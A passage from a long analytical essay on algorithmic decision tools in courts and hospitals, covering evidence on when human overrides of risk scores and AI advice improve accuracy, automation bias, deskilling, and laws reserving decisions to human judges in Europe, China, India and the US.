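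Designers can also provide for exceptions openly. In the American liver system, a doctor who thinks a patient's score understates the urgency can apply to a national board for an exception and appeal if it refuses, as OPTN's *Further Enhancements to the National Liver Review Board* explains. Other doctors then see the reasons, whereas nobody on the kidney list could see them when Marcus's kidney went elsewhere. PSC Support reports that the draft review of the British scheme also recommended an appeals process, measures of quality of life, and an end to the unadjusted use of age. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, one of the score's published critics, would help lead the changes.

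Ten years passed between the patient group's warning and that review, so a formula's faults can be slow to fix. But once they are fixed, the correction applies to everyone. American laboratories used to adjust a standard estimate of kidney function for race, which made some Black patients look healthier than they were and delayed their entry to the queue. The transplant network later restored the lost waiting time, and ConsultantLive reports that transplants for Black candidates rose without falling for others. In the UK, children had been waiting five times as long as adults for a heart, partly because hearts from donors aged 16 or over went to adults first. According to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026), the transplant service announced on 2 December 2026 that children would get much higher priority from the following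 week.

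## Whether a human with the final word improves the decision

Sarah Meredith's doctors could not override the score that ranked her for a liver. Most courts and hospitals that use such tools allow overrides, hoping that the algorithm will make decisions more consistent and that a doctor or judge will catch its mistakes. Whether this works depends on which recommendations people override.

### When overrides raise accuracy

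Suppose a tool recommends either release or detention, and both kinds of error are equally bad. A judge sees every recommendation and overrides *k* of them. With only two options, reversing a wrong recommendation always gives the right decision, and reversing a right one always gives a wrong decision. If a share *r* of the overrides are right, the judge corrects *rk* errors and makes (1 − *r*)*k* new ones. The number of correct decisions changes by

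*rk* − (1 − *r*)*k* = *k*(2*r* − 1),

which is positive only if *r* is greater than one half. Overrides therefore raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right.

Take 1,000 cases in which the tool is right 800 times and the judge overrides 100 recommendations.

| Share of overrides that are right | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 40 | 820 |
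| 50% | 50 | 50 | 800 |
| 40% | 40 | 60 | 780 |
| 20% (overrides at random) | 20 | 80 | 740 |

If a tool is wrong in 20% of cases, a judge whose overrides are right 40% of the time is twice as good as chance at spotting its mistakes. After 100 overrides, this judge could name 40 defendants whom the tool got wrong, but the other 60 overrides would have introduced errors, so the court would make fewer errors if the judge always followed the tool. Better tools are harder to improve on. If the tool were right in 950 of 1,000 cases, it would make only 50 errors, so a judge who overrode 100 recommendations could at best break even.

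The condition changes if one error is worse than the other. Suppose a wrongful release is four times as bad as a needless detention. Detaining people the algorithm recommended releasing is then worthwhile if more than 20% of them would have offended. Releasing people it recommended detaining is worthwhile only if more than 80% of them would not have offended. In medicine, a doctor can also replace one wrong diagnosis with another, so a hospital has to count directly how many wrong diagnoses doctors correct and how many right ones they change to wrong ones.

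All these comparisons are between a judge using the tool and the tool alone. A court may care more about whether judges decide better with the tool than without it, which they can do even if they decide no better than the tool alone.

### Bail judges who overrule the algorithm

Courts can rarely calculate *r* because of the selective labels problem: no one observes what jailed defendants would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, worked around this problem for bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. They compared the people each judge released with the people the algorithm would have released if it had released the same number. Matching the numbers keeps a judge who overrides the tool only because he prefers to release more people from looking like a bad forecaster. They used the near-random assignment of cases to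 judges to estimate how the people the algorithm chose would have behaved, as Arnold, Dobbie and Hull had in New York.

On average, overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. Angelova and colleagues gave the same 90% and 10% figures in the version they later published in the *Review of Economic Studies*. The study covered 62 judges, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, so only about six beat the algorithm.

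The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar records. The two groups had similar politics and years of experience, although far fewer of the better judges had worked in law enforcement. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm did not have. Angelova and colleagues collected such details from case reports, including aggravating circumstances and whether the defendant lived out of state. The better judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The weaker judges more often jailed people with an out-of-state address, which predicts misconduct poorly.

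The weaker judges also reacted to unrelated cases. If they had recently heard a case in which another defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on bail, they jailed more low-risk people. The better judges mostly ignored such cases. In the terms of Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's model, the better judges used more *U* and added less *ε*.

The weaker judges' overrides widened the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants with the same risk of misconduct, while the better judges' overrides narrowed it. This makes it hard to defend the weaker judges' lower accuracy as a result of pursuing fairness. They also could not justify their overrides on grounds of mercy or punishment, because the law required them to consider only the risk of misconduct.

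A court could let only the judges who override the algorithm well continue to do so. It would have to identify them by tracking what happened to the people they released, since a judge's experience and politics are poor predictors of this skill. It would also have to tell nine in ten judges that they could no longer override the algorithm.

### One tool in Wisconsin and Utah

A randomised trial can show what the same officials decide with and without a tool. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the official at a defendant's first hearing chooses between a signature bond, which requires no payment, and cash bail. From 2017 to 2019, officials received the PSA's scores and recommendation in a randomly chosen half of hearings. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial.

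Officials agreed with the PSA's recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw it, but the overall error rate did not change significantly. The share of people who had to post cash bail needlessly did not change significantly either, nor did the share who got a signature bond and were then arrested again.

These overrides look better than those in the mid-Atlantic city, because the PSA tended to be needlessly harsh. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that anyone who thinks needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in a new arrest should prefer unaided officials to the PSA alone. Below that ratio, they could not tell from the data which was better. Llama 3, an open-weight language model, was also too harsh when the researchers gave it the same facts. One plausible reason the two places differ is that a weaker tool leaves more mistakes for people to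 find.

The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), shows that the tool influenced decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the official could see the PSA and 58% when the official could not. But 28% of all defendants in the PSA group were arrested for a new crime, compared with 27% of the others. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly either.

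Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The scores may have sorted people poorly, since rates of missed court dates rose only modestly from the lowest scores to the highest. The type of bail may also have made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If the other 95% would behave the same either way, choosing better between the two cannot prevent much crime, whoever makes the choice.

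Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, build this problem into the way they judge decisions. They sort defendants into four types:

- those who would stay out of trouble under either decision
- those who would be arrested again under either decision
- those whom cash bail would keep out of trouble
- those whom cash bail would push into trouble

An ordinary risk score estimates only what happens after release, so it cannot show which high-risk people bail would deter.

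They applied the method to a second trial of the PSA, covering 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties, where judges decide from the paperwork without a hearing. Judges who did not see the PSA released 18% of people without requiring cash bail, while those who saw it released 24%. In Utah the judges were harsher than the tool, so its advice made them more lenient. The more harm one thinks cash bail does, the stronger the case that the advice improved their decisions. For many other ways of valuing the errors, the data did not show whether the advice made the decisions better or worse.

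### Virginia's judges and young offenders

Virginia gave its sentencing judges a risk assessment tool in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk people out of prison. Doleac (2019) presented early figures showing that people who scored just above the low-risk cutoff were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than those just below it. People this close to the cutoff are otherwise much alike, so the low-risk label itself probably made the difference.

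Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found no detectable improvement in public safety and no fall in incarceration. Judges systematically departed from the recommendations. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), reviewing such research in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, note that judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores and used the scores less over time.

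Youth predicts reoffending, but many people think it makes an offender less blameworthy. A judge might expect a 19-year-old to offend again and still think a long sentence unjust. If the judge overrides the algorithm to give a shorter sentence and the young man does reoffend, a count of correct and incorrect overrides will include this one as a mistake, although the judge's forecast was right. The override condition therefore suits bail, which legally depends mostly on a forecast, much better than a sentence like Smith's.

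Some other departures are harder to defend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Virginia's judges tended to depart from the tool by giving Black defendants longer sentences. Stevenson and Doleac's simulations suggest that following the tool strictly would have shortened sentences and sent fewer people to prison, with slightly more reoffending, an outcome roughly in line with what the legislature had wanted.

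Human discretion can narrow racial gaps as well as widen them. Lee and colleagues describe a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose staff decide which reports to investigate. The gap in investigation rates between Black and white children would have been 20% under the algorithm alone, but staff using their own judgement cut it to 9%. After a bail reform in Kentucky, by contrast, judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

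### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

A tool can also help a judge without recommending a decision. Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and had 2.26 million cases pending in 2024. For *Courts of Tomorrow* (2026), Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash worked with the country's judiciary to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models and can search about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes.

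Researchers randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. One group of 1,197 got a chatbot and a course on using it in court work. Another 180 got the chatbot and a general course on law and technology, and 182 got only the general course. Judges who took the course on using the chatbot used it about four times as much as those who got it with the general course.

Districts with more judges from the tailored course resolved more cases. A district with a typical share of these judges resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly, and the quality of opinions seemed to improve slightly. To measure quality, the researchers had a GPT model compare opinions that the same judge had written before and after the training. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choices about 71% of the time, and with each other 73% of the time.

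This is good evidence that the chatbot and training made courts faster. It is weaker evidence about whether they made decisions better, because a losing party may not appeal a wrong judgment if an appeal costs too much. The judges mostly asked for help with legal research and drafting. The tailored course steered them towards tasks such as improving their own drafts, and away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers take longer to check. A person can catch a machine's mistakes much more easily in a paragraph they know than in a list of unfamiliar precedents.

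### Doctors with AI advice

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, the broadest evidence on whether people and AI do better together. People with AI usually did better than people alone. But on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision.

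The effect of giving people the final word depended on whether they or the AI were more accurate alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. People who know more than the AI seem better at telling when to ignore it. This is a concern for medicine, because AI now makes better diagnoses from text than most doctors. But the experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they are weak evidence about recent models.

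Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) studied 180 radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. The radiologists read chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their readings, but on average the predictions did not. Confident predictions helped, while uncertain ones made the readings worse.

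The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, and they mistakenly treated the two as independent, although both came from the same image. If the radiologist's reading and the AI's prediction are both based on the same faint shadow, their agreement is weaker evidence of disease than agreement between two independent tests.

Doctors may also fail to benefit from a tool that is much better than they are. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those with only the usual reference materials scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, which means many of the doctors could have done better by copying its answers.

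The same question arises when doctors depart from written guidelines. Angelova and colleagues cite research on atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, that found no measurable justification for most of these departures. They also cite a study in which doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medicines. The doctors may know when a guideline does not fit, or they may trust their own judgment too much.

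### Accepting bad advice and ignoring good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

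Judges, by contrast, seem to give risk scores too little weight. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign in the available research that judges rely on them too heavily. One possible reason for the difference is that a radiologist and a program are looking for the same thing, while a judge may think the score leaves out much of what matters. But most of the research covers simple scores in American courts, and judges might find a fluent written recommendation from a language model harder to resist.

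Lee and colleagues tested how much a score sways experts in another field, university admissions. Officers at a selective American university read 19,545 applications, each with a score from one of two equally accurate models, chosen at random. The models gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants, but applicants were hardly any more likely to get in when the officer saw the higher score. The officers therefore protected applicants from an arbitrary choice between models, but a score with so little effect on who got in probably did little to improve the decisions.

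Recommendations can also influence people without persuading them. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail cases in which judges received a recommendation only some of the time. A lenient recommendation raised the rate of lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges may face less blame when someone they release goes on to offend if the tool had recommended leniency. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* models this effect by treating the recommendation as a default that a judge or doctor sees a disadvantage in rejecting.

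People can err by accepting bad advice or by overriding good advice. Telling them to trust the tool either more or less will reduce one kind of error and increase the other. They need to know when the tool is likely to be wrong, and people are often bad at this. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which human monitors were less likely to step in when the recommendations were least accurate. Explanations don't reliably help. Price (2024), in *Comment on Chapters 1 and 4*, describes research in which doctors did better than the model alone when they received a detailed and accurate explanation of its advice, but worse when the explanation was brief, or detailed but only partly accurate.

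### Losing the skill to check

A doctor who relies on a tool may gradually become worse at noticing its mistakes. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for such deskilling at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. Doctors there still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate in examinations without AI fell to 22.4%.

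The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a drop of six percentage points within months is worrying. But the study was observational and compared two periods. The patients examined without AI may have changed between them, and the doctors may have become busier. The study also could not show whether the loss would last or whether some regular practice without AI would prevent it.

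If using a tool does erode doctors' skills, a hospital can't rely on a trial from the tool's first year to show how well doctors will supervise it in its fifth. Their overrides might be right 60% of the time at first and less than half the time later, without anyone deciding to change the system. Deskilling matters a great deal when the tool fails, so it is less of a concern if the tool is always available and nearly always right.

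### Ben Green's objection to nominal oversight

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and found that most depended on oversight that research suggests people cannot reliably provide. The promise of human review makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty tool. It also shifts blame for the tool's mistakes from the officials who bought it to the front-line worker who failed to catch them.

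Price argues that regulators and designers of medical AI tend to imagine a well-trained doctor with time to examine each recommendation, but the person in the room may be exhausted, or may not be a specialist. Price adds that AI may be most valuable where specialists are scarce, and a safeguard that depends on a specialist will not work there. People also want different things from the doctor's involvement. A hospital may want fewer errors, a patient may want to be treated with dignity, and doctors may want to keep their authority.

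The evidence supports much of Green's argument, but human oversight can work, and a blanket claim that it fails would be as careless as the policies Green criticises. Most bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city made the algorithm's results worse, and wrong suggestions misled even experienced radiologists. But the Wisconsin officials avoided needless bail that following the PSA would have imposed, and the Allegheny staff reduced a racial gap. Lee and colleagues also cite a study in which child-protection hotline staff were less likely to follow a score when it misestimated the risk.

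Green would require an agency to show in advance that the tool suits the task and that the people supervising it can do what the policy expects of them. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. Green therefore puts the burden of proof on those who want to add an algorithm, and London on those who want to keep a less accurate human. An agency could satisfy both by testing the human alone, the tool alone and the two together before choosing.

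Someone who values human decisions for their own sake might argue that a judge should have the final word even if it does not improve accuracy. Green's objection is a problem for this view too. A defendant is owed someone who has considered his case, and a judge who approves a score in a few seconds has signed the order without doing that.

### Ways to divide the work

Several designs try to make people do more than glance at the machine's answer. One has them record their own judgement before they see the advice. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who committed to an answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, so the design reduced automation bias but also made people less likely to accept correct advice.

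In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, Everett and colleagues showed some clinicians the AI's opinion before they formed their own and others only afterwards. In both groups, the AI then summarised where the two opinions agreed and differed. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who saw it second scored 82%, and those with only the usual reference materials scored 75%. The difference between the first two groups could be due to chance, so the summary may have mattered more than the order.

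Another design divides the cases between humans and algorithms. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists learn to combine the evidence better, a hospital should usually give an X-ray either to a radiologist or to the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI advice. Some X-rays would then get no human reading, which many patients might not accept.

AI can reduce radiologists' role in breast screening without removing it. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial compared this with AI-supported screening in more than 105,000 women. In the AI-supported group, an AI first scored each mammogram for risk. Two radiologists then read those with the highest scores and one read each of the rest, all with access to the AI's findings. AI-supported screening required 44% fewer readings. In the final results (Gommers et al., 2026), it caught 80.5%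 of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, with no increase in false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, but the trial could establish only that AI-supported screening was no worse on this measure.

The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study replaced one of the two radiologists who normally read each mammogram with an AI. Among about 55,000 women, one radiologist and the AI found 261 cancers, while two radiologists found 250. When any reader flagged an image, radiologists discussed it before deciding whether to call the woman back.

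These are the most encouraging results on people and AI working together. In each case, the AI either determined how much human attention an image received or acted as a separate reader, and radiologists still decided whether to recall a patient. Mammography also suits this approach unusually well, because most images are normal and later tests show who had cancer.

Dividing cases helps less in bail decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for the best rule for when to show officials the PSA, and found it worth showing only for defendants with high scores and a warning of violence. That rule would have prevented only about ten errors per 1,000 cases.

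Courts and hospitals can also ask people to explain their overrides. The judge in the earlier example overrides 100 recommendations and is right in 40 of them. If having to write a reason deters 60 of these overrides, 12 of them right, then 28 of the remaining 40 are right, and the court makes 816 correct decisions instead of 780. If the paperwork deters good and bad overrides equally, 16 of the remaining 40 are right and the total is 792, which is still worse than following the tool every time. For a judge whose overrides are right 60% of the time, paperwork that deters both equally would do harm, because it would prevent more good overrides than bad ones.

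A written reason is more useful if someone later compares it with what happened. A court that recorded both could find, for example, that "threatened the victim at the hearing" was usually a good reason to override the tool and that "lives out of state" was not. It could then add the good reason to the tool's data and warn judges against the bad one. It would still learn little about how the people its judges jailed would have behaved if released.

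## Which court decisions are reserved to human judges

Laws and court rules reserve some decisions to human judges, regardless of the evidence on overrides. These rules vary in strictness. Italy forbids a machine to decide a case but lets a judge read its recommendation. Wisconsin limits how much a risk score may influence a sentence. A committee of India's Supreme Court has proposed that no court should use AI to produce risk scores.

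Suppose a program recommends a nine-year sentence for John Smith and estimates a 30% chance that he will commit another robbery. An Italian judge could apparently read both figures, as long as the judge made the decision. A Wisconsin judge could see the 30% estimate but could not use it to choose between nine years and twelve. Under the Indian proposal, the program could suggest nine years but could not give the judge the 30% estimate.

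### Bans on judgment by machine alone

The best-known rule of this kind is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Its main provision gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly serious way. Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges, quotes this provision in his speech *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (2026).

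A rule against "solely" automated decisions still allows a judge to read a program's proposed judgment, consider it and adopt it. Under European regulators' guidance, token involvement is not enough. The judge must have the power to change the result and must really consider doing so, but an outsider can rarely tell whether the judge did consider it.

Article 22 also makes exceptions for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person explicitly consents to, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. A member state could therefore create an automated small-claims court by statute without breaching Article 22. The article would not help Smith, because the GDPR leaves criminal proceedings to a separate directive. That directive has a similar rule and exception for decisions that a law authorises.

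In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice broadened what counts as a decision based "solely" on automated processing. A lender had refused a woman in Germany a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning might apply to a risk score that judges nearly always follow, although the case concerned credit.

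Italy's rule is simpler and has no exception for consent. Article 15 of Law 132/2025, which took effect in October 2025, applies whenever courts use AI. It reserves to the judge every decision on the meaning and application of the law, on the facts and evidence, and on the ruling. A judge may still read an AI's analysis of the evidence before deciding whom to believe.

China's Supreme People's Court took a similar position in an opinion of December 2022. AI may not replace judges however far the technology advances, so the ban does not depend on judges being more accurate than AI. AI output is for reference only, and a judge may stop using it at any time. But the same opinion encourages courts to use software that warns when a judgment departs from those in similar cases. A judge who expects a warning about an unusually lenient sentence may decide that leniency is not worth the trouble, so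 discretion can shrink even though a human signs every judgment.

The EU's AI Act regulates judicial AI rather than banning it. The Act treats a system as high-risk if it helps a court research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case, but not if it only schedules hearings. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them, and to help those people stay alert to automation bias. Experiments with doctors give some reason to doubt that alertness is enough. The Act's preamble adds that the final decision must remain a human-driven activity, but a preamble only guides how a law is interpreted and creates no duty by itself.

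The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties that cover courts to December 2027 at the latest, so that companies and regulators would have time to agree on technical standards.

### Limits on relying on a score

France has restricted courts' use of automated profiles since 1978. Under Article 47 of its data protection law, a court decision that involves assessing someone's behaviour may not be based on automated processing of personal data meant to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. This part of the article does not include the word "solely", so a French judge who based a sentence partly on a personality score would seem to break the law, even with other good reasons for the sentence.

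The French rule does not cover a program that estimates compensation for a broken leg, because such a program does not evaluate anyone's personality. Vos cites a recent report in which the French group Le Club des Juristes recommends considering algorithms for this kind of claim.

In 2019 France also made it a crime to reuse judges' names to compare or predict their decisions. The ban protects judges from lawyers who shop for a lenient court and from politicians who want to punish lenient judges. But it also makes noise harder to find, because research like the Harris County study, which grouped thousands of rulings by magistrate, could be legally risky in France.

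American courts allow much more. In 2013 Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also driven the car during a shooting, which he denied. COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not challenge a secret formula, that the score described a group of people and not him, and that it wrongly took account of his sex.

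In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use COMPAS risk scores. Judges may consider a score when choosing the conditions of supervision or looking for low-risk offenders who could stay out of prison. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community. The judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report that contains a COMPAS score must carry warnings, including that the formula is a trade secret and that some studies have questioned whether it treats minority offenders fairly.

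These limits are difficult to enforce. Loomis's judge said that the sentence would have been the same without the score, but a judge could sincerely give independent reasons for a sentence and still have made it longer because of the score. Researchers can test a score's influence only across many cases, as they did in Dane County, where seeing the PSA made officials harsher on high-scoring defendants.

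The AI Act's only outright ban on predicting crime has applied since February 2025. It prohibits using AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit an offence. The word "solely" again limits the ban, so a tool that also uses verifiable facts about past crimes is probably classed as high-risk and remains lawful.

### India's draft ban on risk scores

On 3 June 2026 the AI Committee of India's Supreme Court published the draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026*, which would apply to every court and tribunal in the country. The draft would forbid courts to reach any outcome through an algorithm "alone" or "solely" on the basis of AI-generated information. AI could not decide a case or pass a sentence without human review, and a person would make the final decision. In these respects, the draft resembles Italy's law.

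The rule on risk scoring is much stricter. The draft defines risk scoring as using an AI system to give someone a number or category that estimates the probability of future behaviour, such as committing a crime or missing court. Courts could not do this "for any purpose". The draft lists flight risk, reoffending, eligibility for bail and the credibility of parties or witnesses as examples, although credibility is not really a future behaviour. Another clause would stop courts from using AI to predict or profile the conduct of parties, accused people, witnesses or lawyers.

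The prohibition would apply even if a judge treated the score as advice, because the court would not be allowed to produce the score. A defendant's consent would not lift the prohibition. A chief justice could relax most of the draft's provisions for a particular court or system, but not its prohibitions.

It is less clear which formulas count as AI. The definition covers machine-based systems that infer, learn and generate predictions from data. It mentions algorithms as an example but excludes general-purpose software without AI. A clerk who adds up nine facts on paper to get a PSA score would probably not be using AI, but a model trained on thousands of past bail cases would clearly be AI. The rule could therefore let courts keep a crude formula but bar a more accurate one.

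The draft rules are oddest on sentencing. Mishra's *Business Standard* report, *SC releases draft rules for use of AI in courts*, lists sentencing and "influencing judicial deliberations" among the things AI could not do. But the draft expressly allows AI output on sentencing questions if the judge treats it as "advisory only" and evaluates it independently. A program would therefore be allowed to recommend nine years for Smith but not to estimate his chance of reoffending. If the program had learned from past sentences, and judges had given longer ones to people they thought dangerous, its recommendation might still reflect a forecast of reoffending. A separate clause bans unexplainable systems that could affect someone's liberty, and it might exclude such a program if someone noticed the problem.

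The draft would still require courts to "actively seek opportunities" to use AI where it reduces delays or widens access to justice, and anyone who refused permission for a tool would have to give written reasons. With approval, courts could use AI to translate judgments, transcribe hearings, find precedents and schedule cases.

Forbes India's *India's AI court regulations put judicial accountability first* defends the draft by arguing that courts depend on legitimacy rather than raw accuracy, because people accept decisions they see as fair even when they lose. This is a reasonable defence of human judgment in general, but it is less convincing for bail, where a judge barred from seeing an algorithm's forecast still has to make one. If Indian judges are like those in New York, many of their forecasts will be worse than a good formula's. But a formula trained on arrests could repeat any caste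 or religious bias in policing, and American courts have often bought weak tools. Allowing scores only after independent testing would deal with both problems, though it would be more work for courts than a ban.

None of this is in force yet. The committee extended the deadline for comments from 20 June to 15 July 2026. According to ETV Bharat's *AI May Support Judicial Process, But Can Never Replace Judges* (2026), Chief Justice Surya Kant still described the rules as a draft on 1 October. No court seems to have adopted them by early December. Each High Court's chief justice would choose when the rules took effect in that court and the courts below it, so start dates might differ. Some High Courts already have rules of their own. Mondaq's *Use Of Artificial Intelligence (AI) In Courts* reports that Kerala's rules bar judges from drafting judgments with generative AI and require a person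 to countersign everything an AI produces.

### Vos on consent and small disputes

Vos expects machines to decide many more cases than the Italian or Indian rules would allow. He set out this view in two speeches in 2026 as Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales. He estimates that about 15 million disputes arise there every year, and people now use chatbots to turn a pile of papers into a legal claim at no cost. He thinks the courts will face far more cases and that machines will soon decide routine ones as reliably as judges, at a fraction of the cost.

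In his February speech, *Justice for all, justice for the accused*, Vos (2026) argues that most people will accept a rougher solution to a dispute about £50 than to one about millions. He expects them to want a machine for their minor disputes once they see how much faster and cheaper it is. His example is eBay, which claims to resolve 60 million disputes a year online, free of charge and within 48 hours of referral.

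He would still keep some decisions for people. In February he said everyone has a fundamental human right to have other humans decide final outcomes, unless the parties have accepted another method in advance. In April he said human judges are necessary for "final appellate decisions" about basic legal rights. He reasons that a court is the last resort. A government may use AI to set someone's pension, but a person who thinks the pension is wrong needs somewhere to challenge it. He therefore thinks people should give up a human judge only after giving fully informed consent and after Parliament has debated and changed the law.

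Vos also doubts that a machine can be an "independent and impartial tribunal", which Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees to anyone facing a criminal charge or a dispute over civil rights. He treats the question as open.

A right to a human appeal is much weaker than a right to a human trial. If a machine decided 1,000 claims and 30 were appealed, no judge would see the other 970. Vos acknowledges that this arrangement raises problems about where to draw the line. He is also sceptical of the alternative, having a judge check each machine decision, because the checking would use up much of the time saved. This view conflicts somewhat with the AI Act's requirement for effective oversight. The Act does not bind Britain, which is outside the EU, but Vos worries that ignoring it could put off European investors.

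Relying on both sides' consent to a machine's decision creates problems. Suppose a tenant wants an £800 deposit back and can have a machine's decision in two days or a judge's in a year. A tenant who needs the money for the next flat has little real choice. The offer does not leave the tenant worse off, because the year's wait already existed, but it would if the government used the machine as a reason to employ fewer judges. The landlord gains from delay and can refuse consent, so a system that needs both sides to agree may fail in the cases where speed matters most.

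Vos may also be wrong that acceptance will depend on the size of the dispute. In the survey experiment by Chen and colleagues, people marked down an algorithm about as much for refusing a camera refund as for refusing a lighter prison sentence. Vos's eBay example shows that people will use a fast private service, but a buyer who loses on eBay can usually still go to court.

His proposals are not official policy. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026) summarises a statement by the UK's senior judges that AI is there to support their decisions, not replace them.

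### Choosing an AI arbitrator

People can already agree to have a private arbitrator decide their dispute instead of a judge, and courts will normally enforce the result. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association began to offer an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that can be decided from documents without witnesses. Both sides must opt in. The AI analyses the claims and drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator then reviews and signs, so this is still decision support. The makers of a rival system, Arbitrus.ai, want to remove the human arbitrator and argue that American law lets parties agree to this.

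United States law may allow parties to choose an algorithm as their arbitrator, since the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 does not expressly require an arbitrator to be human. But Congress plainly had people in mind when it passed the Act, and a losing party would have good reason to ask a court to rule on the point. In France, only a natural person can be an arbitrator in a domestic case, and an online arbitration service may not rely on an algorithm alone, even if both parties would accept one.

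It matters a good deal whether people chose a machine or got one unexpectedly. In *LaPaglia v. Valve Corp.*, a man who had lost an arbitration against the video game company Valve asked a federal court in California to cancel the decision, claiming that the arbitrator had secretly outsourced it to AI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) reports that he pointed to false statements in the decision that nobody had presented at the hearing, and to a ChatGPT response saying that the text was probably written by AI. The court dismissed the case on procedural grounds, so it never decided whether secret outsourcing would be a reason to cancel a decision. It probably should be, because LaPaglia had agreed to accept the decision of a particular kind of decision-maker, and if he was right he did not get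 one.

### How American judges use AI

Parties usually can't tell whether a judge has used AI, so most of what is known comes from judges themselves. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed a survey to a random sample of 502 US federal judges in December 2025. Of the 112 who replied, 61.6% used at least one AI tool in their work, though 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The most common use was legal research, at 30%.

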